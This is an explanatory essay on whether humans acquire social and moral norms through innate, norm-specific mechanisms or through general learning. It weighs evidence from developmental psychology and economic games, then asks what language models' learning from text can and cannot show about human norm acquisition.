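# What Large Language Models Show About How Humans Acquire Social and Moral Norms

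## The dispute over how humans come to have norms

Social norms are a group's shared standards for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. They range from rules against killing and theft to how close to stand to someone in conversation, and every known human society has them. For about twenty years, psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists have argued over whether people inherit mental machinery specifically for acquiring norms, or build the ability in childhood from general learning abilities and extensive contact with other people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, provide a new kind of evidence because they acquire detailed knowledge of norms by training on text, without a component built for norms. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what each side claims about humans.

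The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* counts both the rule against breaking promises and rules about how loudly to talk as norms. Some norms are written into law, while others are rules that hardly anyone could put into words, such as how long to hold a superior's gaze. Norm content is what a particular norm requires or forbids, for instance that cousins may not marry. Norm psychology is the set of mental processes by which people learn norms, follow them, hold others to them and talk about them. Most people in the debate accept that children learn norm content from those around them, since children pick up the norms of the group they grow up in, whatever their ancestry. The dispute is mainly about norm psychology.

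### Sripada and Stich's model

Sripada and Stich's chapter *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006) gave the inherited-machinery view the form that most of its defenders still use. The two philosophers define a norm as a rule about what is required, permissible or forbidden that holds whether or not any law or institution backs it. People follow such rules partly as ends in themselves, which Sripada and Stich call intrinsic motivation. One of their examples is a traveller who tips at a highway restaurant she will never visit again.

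Their model has two parts. An acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that signals a norm, infers the norm and passes it to an execution mechanism, which stores it in a "norm database" and puts it to use. Suppose a small boy sees his aunt glare at a guest who has begun eating before the others. The acquisition mechanism registers the glare as a sign of a norm and infers something like "wait until everyone has food". The execution mechanism stores that rule, motivates the boy to wait at the next meal and, when his sister starts early, makes him angry enough to tell on her. Acquisition begins early in life and runs automatically and involuntarily, though it may wind down some time after adolescence. On this view, both mechanisms are innate, meaning that they come mainly from the genes, and both are specialised for norms.

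In a later summary, Stich writes that the acquisition mechanism's job is to find the norms whose violation is typically punished. But the original chapter expresses doubt that punishment can be the only cue, because children learn some rules without ever seeing anyone break them. The chapter also leaves open whether the mind stores norms as sentences or compares new cases with remembered examples, such as stealing from the church collection plate.

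Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, describe a family of later accounts with much the same components: a distinct norm system, rules of thumb about whom to copy (prestigious people, for example), and intrinsic motives to conform to norms and enforce them. The shared position, which can be called mechanism nativism, is that people learn the content of their norms using inherited mechanisms specialised for norms.

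### Four lines of evidence

Sripada and Stich base their case on facts that, they argue, would be hard to explain without innate mechanisms. Heyes, an experimental psychologist at Oxford, groups these facts in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) under universality, importance, early development and intrinsic motivation. She disputes few of them, but objects that nobody has explained why they should count as evidence for mechanisms specific to norms rather than for general learning.

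Even culturally isolated hunter-gatherer groups have norms and sanctions, which Sripada and Stich take as a sign of an ancient, inherited mechanism. Their chapter also documents how much the content of norms varies. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado. The ban on sex within the nuclear family is nearly universal, but brothers openly married sisters in Roman Egypt. Heyes answers that societies could each have developed norms independently, because they face similar problems of cooperation and their members share the same general abilities. She grants that this would be hard to believe if every society had exactly the same rules, but societies differ both in their rules and in how much weight they give to norms. Michele Gelfand's cross-cultural research finds many strict norms and little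 tolerance of deviance in India and Japan, and fewer, weaker norms in the Netherlands and Ukraine. Heyes acknowledges that none of this counts against an inherited mechanism, so the universality of norms is roughly neutral evidence.

The argument from importance is that norms regulate food, sex, status and the choice of mates, so they affect who has children, and natural selection can therefore act on norm-following. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, had already offered literacy as a counterexample. Reading is very important in many societies, and readers develop specialised brain mechanisms for it, but writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for those mechanisms to have evolved genetically. Where selection did act on norm-following, it may have made only small adjustments to abilities that other animals share.

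Evidence from early development looks more promising for the nativist. Children between three and five can tell normative rules from other social rules. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared norms of cooperation and fairness in 15 small-scale societies, they found that much of the variation among adults was already present by age nine. Sripada and Stich add that a child who learns that hitting babies is wrong also gets angry at people who hit babies, though nobody has taught her to get angry.

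That comes close to a real argument for innateness, Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He argued that children know more grammar than they could have learned from the speech around them, so some of that knowledge must come from elsewhere. But such an argument works only if someone has checked what the child had a chance to learn, and Heyes objects that Sripada and Stich did not. Adults pass on their attitudes through tone of voice and casual remarks without meaning to teach. Sripada and Stich's own chapter mentions records of everyday transgressions among children in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York. These children heard repeated instructions, commands and threats. A child who has often seen an angry face after an offence has at least had an example of how to react to offences.

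The best evidence for intrinsic motivation comes from economic games. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 money units to keep or invest. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If everyone invested everything, each ended with 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody invested. A player who invested nothing while the other three invested everything ended with 44. In one version of the game, players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Groups changed after every round and everyone stayed anonymous, so a punisher could expect no later benefit. Still, 84.3 per cent of players punished at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more.

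Heyes concludes that the claim of an intrinsic motive to punish is "in good shape", citing an experiment in which people paid to punish even though they believed that the offender would never find out. But she denies that the motive needs a norm-specific source. Players may come to the laboratory with a mistaken expectation of meeting again, and a motive that feels intrinsic could itself be a product of learning. Players are also always watched by an experimenter, and in more natural settings Western adults seldom pay to punish wrongs done to third parties when no one is looking. Heyes also points to rats, mice and hamsters that will work for the chance to fight, as a sign that enjoyment of aggression is old and widespread. This is the least convincing of her replies, because the animal studies do not show how enjoyment of fighting would lead a person to pay to fine a stranger for cheating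 somebody else.

### What is common and what is right

If humans have a special mechanism for acquiring norms, one would expect it to distinguish what people should do from what they merely tend to do, but people are surprisingly bad at telling the two apart. In one study that Heyes cites, Roberts and colleagues told children aged 4 to 13 that listening to a certain kind of music was common in a group. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving reasons like "that's not allowed". Eriksson and colleagues asked adults from 30 European countries about questionable acts, such as casual sex or paying cash to avoid tax, and found that ratings of how frequent an act was were positively correlated with ratings of how justifiable it was.

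The influence in a correlation like that could run in either direction, since people may assume that others share their own tolerance. An experiment by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe avoids this problem. They invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and showed adults stagnars of different lengths, each with a note on how good it was for hunting. The length people later considered normal depended on both how often they had seen each length and how good it was for hunting.

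Heyes counts these results against the norm database. Only rules inferred from prescriptive behaviour should enter it, so frequency might sway toddlers or hurried adults but should not affect judgment at every age. A nativist might reply that the mechanism evolved to overgeneralise, because treating common behaviour as required was an advantage in ancestral conditions. Heyes calls that a fudge unless someone specifies the conditions and shows that people still err under those conditions alone. A less strained reply is that a norm-specific mechanism could itself use frequency as a cue, and would then also blend what is common with what is right. Sripada and Stich left open which cues the mechanism uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as unsettled whether the bare fact that most people do something can prompt a person to adopt a norm.

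The stagnar experiment is evidence against this reply, though, because nobody in it was enforcing anything. So is a finding by Foster-Hanson and colleagues that children and adults disapprove of atypical animals too. People seem to blend what is with what ought to be when they think about categories in general. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a reply to her commentators, Heyes (2022) responded favorably to Knobe's suggestion that the mind has hybrid representations of how things are and how they ought to be. Humans would then learn, largely from one another, how to distinguish the two.

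### Heyes's alternative

Heyes's own account sets out to explain behaviour, because she argues that defining norm psychology as the processing of rules assumes in advance that there are rules in the head. She starts from three kinds of behaviour. Compliance is acting as the group approves. Enforcement is reacting well to approved conduct in others and badly to forbidden conduct. Commentary is saying what ought and ought not to be done. A person with full norm competence can do all three and can pick up new norms.

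Young children comply with norms and enforce them through implicit processes, which are fast, automatic, largely unconscious forms of learning that serve many purposes in many species. A toddler learns that giving brings hugs the same way she learns that reaching brings toys. She can also learn both by watching others, as rats and birds can. Enforcement may be even simpler. Humans and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike what is unexpected. A child who sees somebody do a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way feels worse and behaves less warmly, which penalises the deviation without the child thinking of a norm.

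Nativists and Heyes interpret experiments on "normative protest" differently. In these experiments, a child watches an adult handle an object in a certain way. A puppet then handles it differently, and some children, a few as young as 18 months, object with "No!" or "Must go in there!" Nativists think these children are expressing a norm, while Heyes thinks they expected something else and have learned that certain words stop people. To test her account, she proposes making the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's, or rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do. If she is right, children should protest less in the first case and protest against the adult's way of doing it in the second. On the nativist account, neither change should matter much. Nobody had run these experiments when she wrote.

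Explicit processes come later and gain influence in middle childhood. The child begins to represent what others expect as well as what they do, and to reason with concepts such as "allowed" and "required". Heyes's cultural learning account holds that children build this ability from general reasoning and mentalizing, the ability to think about other people's mental states, mainly through conversation. She calls the result a cognitive gadget, a specialised and distinctively human way of thinking that is built in each child through social interaction and has been shaped by cultural rather than genetic selection.

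In support, Heyes notes that children in China help people they have seen helping others from about the age of three, and children in Germany do so from about five. The quality of 10- to 15-year-olds' conversations with parents and peers predicts their moral development. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning rise linearly with years of schooling. We would expect these patterns if talk builds the ability. But they are mostly correlations, and parents who talk well about right and wrong also pass on their genes, which may explain part of the link. Heyes calls for a new behavioural genetics that would record children's opportunities to learn as carefully as their genomes.

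She thinks newborns inherit what she calls a starter kit, which she describes most fully in the *Précis*: more tolerance of other people and more appetite for social rewards than our primate ancestors had, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and greater general capacities for learning, memory and self-control. Newborns follow three dark blobs for longer when the blobs are arranged like a face than when they are upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds of similar pitch. The kit contains nothing about norms, but it brings a child close to many people, keeps her watching and listening to them, and makes their approval rewarding.

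To decide between accounts like these, Heyes extends Chomsky's argument into a general test, the poverty-wealth scheme. The investigator asks whether a child's surroundings hold enough usable information to explain the ability. Too little information points to the genes, while enough information, which she calls wealth of the stimulus, points to learning. The source of a learned ability is nurture if the ability varies with features of the present environment that a child could learn about alone, or by the simple social learning found in many animals. The source is culture if the ability varies with longer-standing features that a child can get only through distinctively human learning from others. The evidence comes from training studies and, more often, from comparisons between ages, between individuals or groups in one society, between societies, and between species.

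Critics have raised two main objections to Heyes's account. Some argue that such a useful gadget would not have stayed cultural, because any gene that made it easier to acquire would have spread until children needed hardly any instruction. Heyes responds by examining the fear of snakes, where biologists have most often claimed to find traces of this process. She argues that genes do seem to draw people's attention to snakes, but that people then learn about snakes by the same computations as they learn about flowers, and the fear fades at the same rate. If genes have adjusted only the inputs to learning even in this case, she sees little reason to expect them to have done more for norms. The philosopher Kim Sterelny worries instead that thinking about norms may be ordinary thinking applied to a special subject, in which case there is no gadget to explain. Heyes admits that he may be right,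 which would mean that even less of the human ability is specific to norms than she supposes.

### Inherited principles and rational learning

Content nativists make a stronger claim than Sripada and Stich do, that some moral rules or principles are themselves genetically inherited. The best-known defenders of this view, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser, follow Chomsky's linguistics in proposing a moral faculty similar to the language faculty, with principles that people apply without being able to state them. Unlike Sripada and Stich, Hauser argues from the poverty of the stimulus, so it would count against him if evidence showed that a learner with no built-in moral principles could extract them from the experience that children have.

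Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have tried to supply evidence of that kind. As Heyes reports, they combine experiments with Bayesian models, which rate each hypothesis by how probable it makes the evidence. In an invented example, a child is trying to work out whether a rule about litter means "don't drop litter" or "see to it that there is no litter", which also forbids walking past a wrapper on the ground. The broad rule forbids twice as many kinds of conduct, all equally likely to come up. The child hears of five violations, all of them cases of dropping litter. The narrow rule makes that evidence 2⁵, or 32, times as probable, since under the broad rule she would expect to have heard of somebody walking past. She therefore settles on a rule about acts without relying on an inherited moral principle.

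Nichols's group argues that general learning of this sort could account for several features that nativists have taken to be inherited: the tendency to read rules as being about acts rather than consequences, the assumption that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, and the different responses people give to moral and conventional offences. But the learner in these models already has the concepts of agent, intention and cause, which Nichols takes to be inherited. His rational learning account denies that moral concepts are innate, but it gives the child a richer start than associative learning requires.

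### Helpers and hinderers

Infants who cannot yet speak have had little chance to absorb moral talk, so a moral response in them would be hard to explain with any account that relies on such talk. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a climber trying to get up a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. Most infants reached for the helper when offered both characters. They also chose a neutral character over the hinderer, and the helper over a neutral character. The psychologists concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by their social conduct is innate.

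Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, offered a simpler explanation. The films also contained conspicuous physical events, such as the climber bouncing, and infants might like whichever character they associate with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber gazed towards its goal, and reported that the gaze drove the preference.

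Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 reached for the helper. The largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, was a coordinated replication across many laboratories, published as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). It did not reproduce the original result either. In one recent success, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported the preference using a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a less noisy measure.

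They may be right, but an infant can look at somebody without approving of them. Nativists can no longer rely on the hill experiment as heavily as they once did. Even a solid preference for helpers would not be a norm, since an infant could like the helper without any idea that others ought to help. Such a preference would be about as consistent with a starter kit as with an inherited moral sense.

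### Pretraining and post-training

Language models are relevant to this dispute as learners whose starting equipment engineers can describe. They learn in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal settings to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it and has not yet been trained to be helpful or polite. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers, judgments from people or other AI systems about which answers are better, and rewards for success at tasks. The pretraining text contains a vast amount of what people have written about right and wrong, including a good deal of commentary in Heyes's sense, but the training penalises the network only for poor predictions. In post-training, developers reward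 some conduct and penalise other conduct, which is much closer to a sanction. When a finished assistant answers a question about norms well, the knowledge may have come from either stage.

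## What a model's success could and could not prove about humans

Linguists were the first to use language models as evidence about what humans inherit. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus implies that a learner with no built-in grammar, relying only on statistical patterns, could not master the rules of a language. Language models write fluent, grammatical prose, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes them as at least an "empiricist existence proof" that such a learner can. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi goes further, arguing that the models undermine nearly every strong claim linguists have made for the innateness of language.

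The same reasoning applied to norms gives an argument in six steps:

1. Language models have norm competence.
2. They contain nothing built specifically for norms.
3. They learned about norms from text that human cultures produced.
4. So a generic learner, one with nothing norm-specific built in, can acquire norm competence from cultural data.
5. Children get enough data of that kind.
6. So humans need no inheritance specialised for norms.

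A model's success on a test of norms directly supports the opening claim, but how much it supports the conclusion about humans depends on all the claims in between.

### Norm content and norm machinery

In most tests, a model judges a described act, such as shouting in church. A good score shows that the model has learned what the norms are and can comment on behavior. Full norm competence also includes complying with norms, enforcing them and being able to learn new ones, and judging described acts is not evidence of any of these.

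Good scores count against content nativism, at least where the case for it rests on the poverty of the stimulus. If a network that began without a moral principle comes to apply it to new cases, then some kind of experience is enough to teach it. Content nativists can still object that the training text includes philosophers' and lawyers' explicit statements of the principle, which four-year-olds don't read.

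A model's success would threaten mechanism nativism much less. As Heyes points out, mechanism nativists tend to leave open whether any norm content is innate, and they already hold that people learn it from those around them. In Sripada and Stich's model, the machinery infers a rule from cues such as a glare across a dinner table and produces a motive to follow it. The writer of a text has often already worked out the rule and stated it, so a person who learns table manners from an etiquette book learns norm content without inferring anything from a glare.

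The separation is not complete, because text also includes novels, letters and court reports, which describe conduct and people's reactions to it without stating a rule. If a model learned norms that nobody in its training text had stated, generic learning would have achieved part of what mechanism nativists attribute to the acquisition mechanism. A model that could work out an unfamiliar group's norms from behaviour and sanctions would be stronger evidence still. Neither result would bear on the other half of Sripada and Stich's model, which supplies the motive to comply and to punish.

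### The no-advantage condition

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, explain when a model's success at learning grammar is evidence about how children learn it. The same reasoning applies to norms. They distinguish the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well, from the environment it learns from. An advantage is anything in either that makes success more likely. To test whether an advantage is necessary, an experimenter trains a model without it. If the model still learns the target, the target can be learned without that advantage. This is likely to be true for humans too, provided the model has no other substantial advantage that humans lack.

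Researchers can deprive a network of some kind of input without harming anyone, but they could not do the same to children. Warstadt and Bowman recall the story that the emperor Frederick II had infants raised without any language to discover which language they would speak.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether children must hear words like "allowed" and "should" to learn the rule that you wait for others before eating. She removes all such talk from a training text, leaving only descriptions of meals and how people reacted, and the model still learns the rule. The model has never seen a face or felt hungry, which makes its success more impressive, since seeing faces could only have helped. But if the text describes a million meals, we can conclude little about a five-year-old, who has sat through about 5,500 at three a day.

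If the model fails, it may have needed the missing words, or it may have needed the faces and voices that children have. A model's failure without something shows that children need it only if the model had every other advantage that a child has. It is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it all of a child's, so Warstadt and Bowman expect to learn more from successes than from failures. For the same reason, they think such experiments are better suited to refuting nativist claims than to supporting them.

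Today's large models do not meet the condition. They train on far more words than any child hears. Warstadt and Bowman add that this text is mostly edited writing, with punctuation, and that the models have more working memory than humans and calculate more precisely. Humans have the advantage of bodily experience, tone of voice and interaction with other people. For norms, the kind of text also matters. A large corpus includes legal codes, sermons, advice columns and long arguments about whether someone was rude. Young children hear plenty of commands and scoldings, but few hear the reasons explained at such length.

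The claim that children get enough data therefore needs its own evidence. A model's success with far more data cannot provide it, because how much is enough depends on how efficiently a child learns. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, show how much learning efficiency can depend on built-in biases. Standard neural networks need many more examples than people do. Bayesian models with strong biases can generalise from a few examples, but they are usually too restrictive for natural language. McCoy and Griffiths transferred a Bayesian model's biases into a neural network, which then learned formal linguistic patterns from a small number of examples. When trained on ordinary English, it also handled recursion better than a standard network did.

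A nativist could argue that this is how children learn, with a strong inherited bias making up for scarce data. But that bias need not be specific to norms. The Bayesian learner in the litter example needed only general concepts such as agent and intention.

Other researchers have tried to close the gap by training networks on data closer to what a child receives. Networks have learned to match words with objects from the head-camera recordings of a single child, and have mastered syntax from about as much language as a child meets in a few years. In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that even here the training environments and learning resources of networks and humans are poorly matched, which puts the anti-nativist conclusions in doubt. He has a point, since a network can go over the same text many times, while a child hears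 most sentences once. But this difference concerns general learning and memory, so even if he is right about grammar, it would take a further argument to show that humans have an innate capacity specialised for norms.

### How generic a transformer is

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process each word in relation to the others in the passage. Nothing in the design refers to people, approval or permission. But every learner has some inductive bias, because without one it would have no basis for preferring one generalisation over another. Warstadt and Bowman therefore allow a model some bias. It can serve as evidence if it has no bias specific to the subject and its general biases are no stronger than a human's.

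They define a learner's innate advantage as the total probability, over the environments it might typically grow up in, that it ends up with an acceptable generalisation:

A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e in which L(e) belongs to H\*

Here L is the learner, L(e) is what it concludes in environment e, and H\* is the set of acceptable conclusions. For grammar, H\* contains the grammars that would pass for a native speaker's. For norms, it would contain the sets of rules that would let someone pass as a member of the group. The formula is more useful for thinking clearly than for measuring, because measuring an infant's advantage directly would require raising her many times.

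Indirect evidence from 2022 and earlier suggests that transformers start with little built in. An older design, the recurrent network, reads words in order, so it favours links between neighbouring words. A transformer receives only a marker of each word's position and has to learn what it means for words to be near each other. Without pretraining, neither design reliably settled on grammatical rules based on the nested structure of sentences, whereas people do. Networks trained on human-like amounts of data were also poor at using a newly learned word in new combinations. Warstadt and Bowman conclude that an infant who has never heard a word is better prepared for human language than an untrained transformer.

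Infants are presumably also better prepared than transformers to learn human norms. But engineers kept the transformer design because it learns human writing so well, and human writing is full of people judging one another. Warstadt and Bowman say it would be surprising if such a successful design had no advantage over humans. The same design also works well in many areas unrelated to language, though, which suggests that the advantage is general.

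It is also unclear where a general bias ends and a specific one begins. Chomsky treated a preference for nested structure as part of an innate endowment for grammar, but people also use nested structure in music and when they sort things into categories. A readiness to notice who approves of whom is equally hard to classify, since it could belong to norm psychology or to social life in general. This is a bigger problem for theories of infants than for using transformers as evidence, because an untrained transformer has no such readiness, however we classify it.

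A language model does not have to find its own teachers, as a child does, because engineers supply its data. Its success therefore cannot show whether the starter kit that the cultural learning account attributes to children is enough for them to find teachers.

A transformer is also generic only before training. During pretraining it learns an enormous amount about human conduct, and if it then learns a strange new rule from a few examples, it can draw on that knowledge, so a widely read adult would be a fairer comparison than a newborn.

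### The people who wrote the text

Even if a transformer has no built-in knowledge of norms, it learns from text written by people who knew a great deal about them. If an inherited mechanism influenced which norms those people adopted and how they wrote about them, their writing would carry traces of it. A model could then reproduce the mechanism's effects without having anything like it. According to this objection, the training data reintroduces the norm-specific machinery that the engineers left out.

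Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, prove a result that makes the objection precise. They study a chain of learners in which each one observes some of the previous learner's behaviour, forms a hypothesis about the language behind it, and produces behaviour for the next learner to observe. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. If learners sample from the posterior, adopting each hypothesis with its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior almost regardless of what the first learner believed or how much data each learner sees. This is because the first learner's belief enters the chain only once, whereas the prior influences every generation. Their subject is language, but *Iterated learning*, a paper on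 the same process in human learners, counts cultural norms among the things people can learn only from others who learned them the same way.

Imagine a community with two possible norms for greeting an elder. Under norm A one bows, and under norm B one shakes hands. Every learner begins with a prior of 0.8 for A. Each sees a single greeting by the previous learner, and people's greetings match their own norm 90 per cent of the time. A learner who sees a bow gives norm A a probability of

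(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.97

and a learner who sees a handshake gives it

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Together, these figures mean that a person who learns from a follower of A ends up with B about 9.4 per cent of the time, and a person who learns from a follower of B ends up with A about 37.4 per cent of the time. Over many learners, the share who follow A, p, settles where switches in the two directions balance, so p × 0.094 = (1 − p) × 0.374, which gives p = 0.8. A founder who shakes hands makes no lasting difference, because the chance of following A rises from 37 per cent for the next learner to 57 per cent for the one after, and reaches 77 per cent by the fifth.

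Suppose an outsider with no preference between the norms reads a long record of the community's greetings. Bows make up 74 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If she knows that greetings match norms 90 per cent of the time, she can solve 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74 and find that 80 per cent of the community follows A. She has then recovered the bias that every learner in the community started with, without sharing it. A language model is in much the same position.

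As a warning this seems right to me only in part, and the proof itself shows why.

 

The prior combines everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits, the biases of a general-purpose learning method, and what the learner knows from other areas of life. Griffiths and Kalish stress that it is not a measure of innate, language-specific constraints. The 0.8 in the example could come from an inherited respect for elders, but it could also arise because bowing is easier to remember, or because children in that community have already learned to lower their heads on other solemn occasions. Heyes reports that Sripada and Stich suggested that emotions and aversions make some norms easier to notice and remember than others. Disgust would influence a culture's writing whether or not it belonged to a mechanism for norms.

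The result also depends on how learners choose a norm. If each learner adopts the most probable norm, the same numbers produce a community in which only 50 per cent follow A. A single handshake lowers the probability of A to 0.31, so the learner adopts B. Every learner therefore copies what they happened to see, and the prior has no effect on the result.

A small change to the example has the opposite effect. Suppose the two norms require the same greeting on half of all occasions, so the learner's evidence favours neither. On those occasions, a learner who always picks the likelier norm will pick A. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the community settles at about 92 per cent A for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. Somebody reading the community's records could not tell whether the learners preferred A strongly or hardly at all.

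Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, show that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a universal or nearly universal pattern does not by itself establish a strong built-in constraint. Genetic evolution may not strengthen the bias later, either. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* simulates genes and languages evolving together. One population began with members who could learn only one type of language, and another began with no preference. Both ended with a very weak inherited bias, yet almost everyone spoke the same type of language.

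Real communities are also more complicated than the chain in the proof, where all learners share one prior and no norm does better than another. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports modelling work in which learners with different biases shared a chain, and the stronger biases prevailed. A few people with firm views could therefore shape a record that everybody else's children read. Griffiths and Kalish also warn that selection could break the link between bias and outcome. Selection among norms is likely, because a group whose norms keep the peace may outlast one whose norms do not. Some of what a model learns from the text may therefore reflect what works for groups rather than what individuals favour.

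The most direct reply to the objection is that children, like the model, learn from people whose norms earlier minds have shaped. On the cultural learning account, this is how children come to have a norm psychology at all. The objection therefore limits what we can explain by claiming that a generic learner can acquire norms from cultural data, but it does not refute the claim. A model only has to learn existing norms, while human learners also have to sustain them. If unbiased learners replaced the people in the greeting example, each still sampling after seeing one greeting, the share following A would fall from 80 per cent to 53 per cent within five generations and then approach 50. Seeing more greetings would slow the decline, but the share would still approach 50 per cent. Something keeps real norms from drifting like this, perhaps inherited biases, learned biases or selection between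 groups, but we cannot determine which from a model's success at learning existing norms.

### Models as cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) object to treating models as minds of any kind. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, and her co-authors compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. They argue that a language model does something similar with text. Humans, by contrast, perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it, and come up with new goals and values. Without people who do that, the technology would have nothing to pass on.

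If this is right, a model's knowledge of norms may be no more surprising than a library's, except that a model can also produce verdicts on cases that none of its texts describes. Farrell and colleagues accept that models reorganise and reconstruct what they summarise. Training also turns a network that contains no information about norms into one that can answer questions about them, which is enough for an argument about learnability, whatever we call the trained model.

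Farrell and colleagues' view is a bigger problem for any attempt to explain where norms come from. People invent norms, argue about them and abandon them, and a good summary of the outcome does not show that generic learning could do the same. They also expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. A familiar question about manners is therefore a weak test, because a model could pass it by summarizing what people have already written.

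Current systems depend on more than text, because tens of thousands of people rate the models' answers during post-training. Those raters have a norm psychology of their own, but so do the adults who correct children, so assistants can still provide some evidence about how humans learn norms. However, an assistant's good answers cannot show what text alone can teach. Researchers need base models, which have not had post-training, to study that.

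### A text-only model as a baseline

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, asked how much of people's ability to reason about beliefs could come from exposure to language. The question matters for norms because Heyes thinks that children build explicit norm psychology partly out of mentalizing. Trott and colleagues use a language model as a baseline, which does not require the model to resemble a child. Its score shows how well a learner can do with only the statistics of language, and anything that people do beyond that needs another explanation.

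One study used 12 short stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves the book to a basket while he is away. The reader completes the sentence "Sean goes to get the book from the ...". In other versions, Sean watches Anna move it. GPT-3, which OpenAI first released in 2020, gave the higher probability to the correct place 74.5 per cent of the time. The 613 people in the analysis, who read one story each, were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

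Trott and colleagues then tried to predict people's answers from GPT-3's probabilities and the wording of the stories. The predictions improved when they added whether Sean had seen the book move, so people were responding to his knowledge in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture. The researchers concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability, but that something else, innate or learned outside language, must explain the rest.

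The positive half of that conclusion is better supported, though the evidence for it has a flaw. OpenAI had further trained the GPT-3 version in the main analysis to follow instructions, so it was not a pure text model. When the models had to produce the missing word themselves, this version scored 73.4 per cent and the largest base model scored 60.4 per cent. Some of the apparent effect of reading may therefore come from the later training.

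The negative half rests on GPT-3's failure to match people, which is weaker evidence than a success would be by Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning. GPT-3 may have done worse because it was too small, or because it had never talked to anyone. Trott and colleagues note that GPT-4, released while the paper was in revision, did substantially better on a range of psychological tests. The human score is also open to question because it excludes 513 people who failed a check on whether they had followed the story. With them included, the people who named one of the two places were right 73.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3.

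Researchers can apply the method to norms by giving the same cases to people and to a base model. They would then test whether some feature of a case, such as whether anyone in the group objected, still helps predict people's verdicts after accounting for the model's answers. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) has already extended the method from beliefs to a set of six tasks that includes inferring emotions and working out what a speaker means.

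Researchers disagree about what passing such a test means. Trott and colleagues describe one position, the "duck test", on which anything that behaves as if it understood beliefs deserves the same credit we would give an infant or an ape. On another, which they call "axiomatic rejection", a system without a body or a social life cannot understand beliefs, so its success shows that the test is bad. The psychologist Tomer Ullman has suggested a middle position, on which a test can be valid for people and invalid for models because the two may reach the same answer by different processes. That seems the safest assumption for norms too. A model's success can then show that text contains the information needed for good verdicts, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands what a norm is.

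### From "could be learned" to "is learned"

If a model with no advantage over a child acquired every part of norm competence, that would show that humans could acquire norms without an inheritance specialised for them, but not that they do. Warstadt and Bowman point out that, in the case of grammar, showing that a bias is unnecessary does not show that it is absent. Something learnable might still be innate because a child born with useful knowledge has a head start over one who must acquire it. Genes seem to give people this kind of head start with snakes.

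Proof that norm competence can be learned would still rule out the nativist argument that it must be innate because nobody could learn it. Nativists would then need direct evidence for the machinery they propose. This would weaken Hauser's case, which relies on the poverty of the stimulus, more than Sripada and Stich's.

To find out how humans learn, researchers can compare how models and humans learn as well as what they learn. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) does this for the critical period, the stage of life after which people find it harder to learn a language. Language models remained far more flexible late in learning than humans do. The paper argues that traits shared by models and humans are more likely to be natural properties of learning, while traits found only in humans are more likely to need innate mechanisms.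 It considers the result strong evidence that experience alone need not produce a critical period, but only weak evidence that innate mechanisms are necessary.

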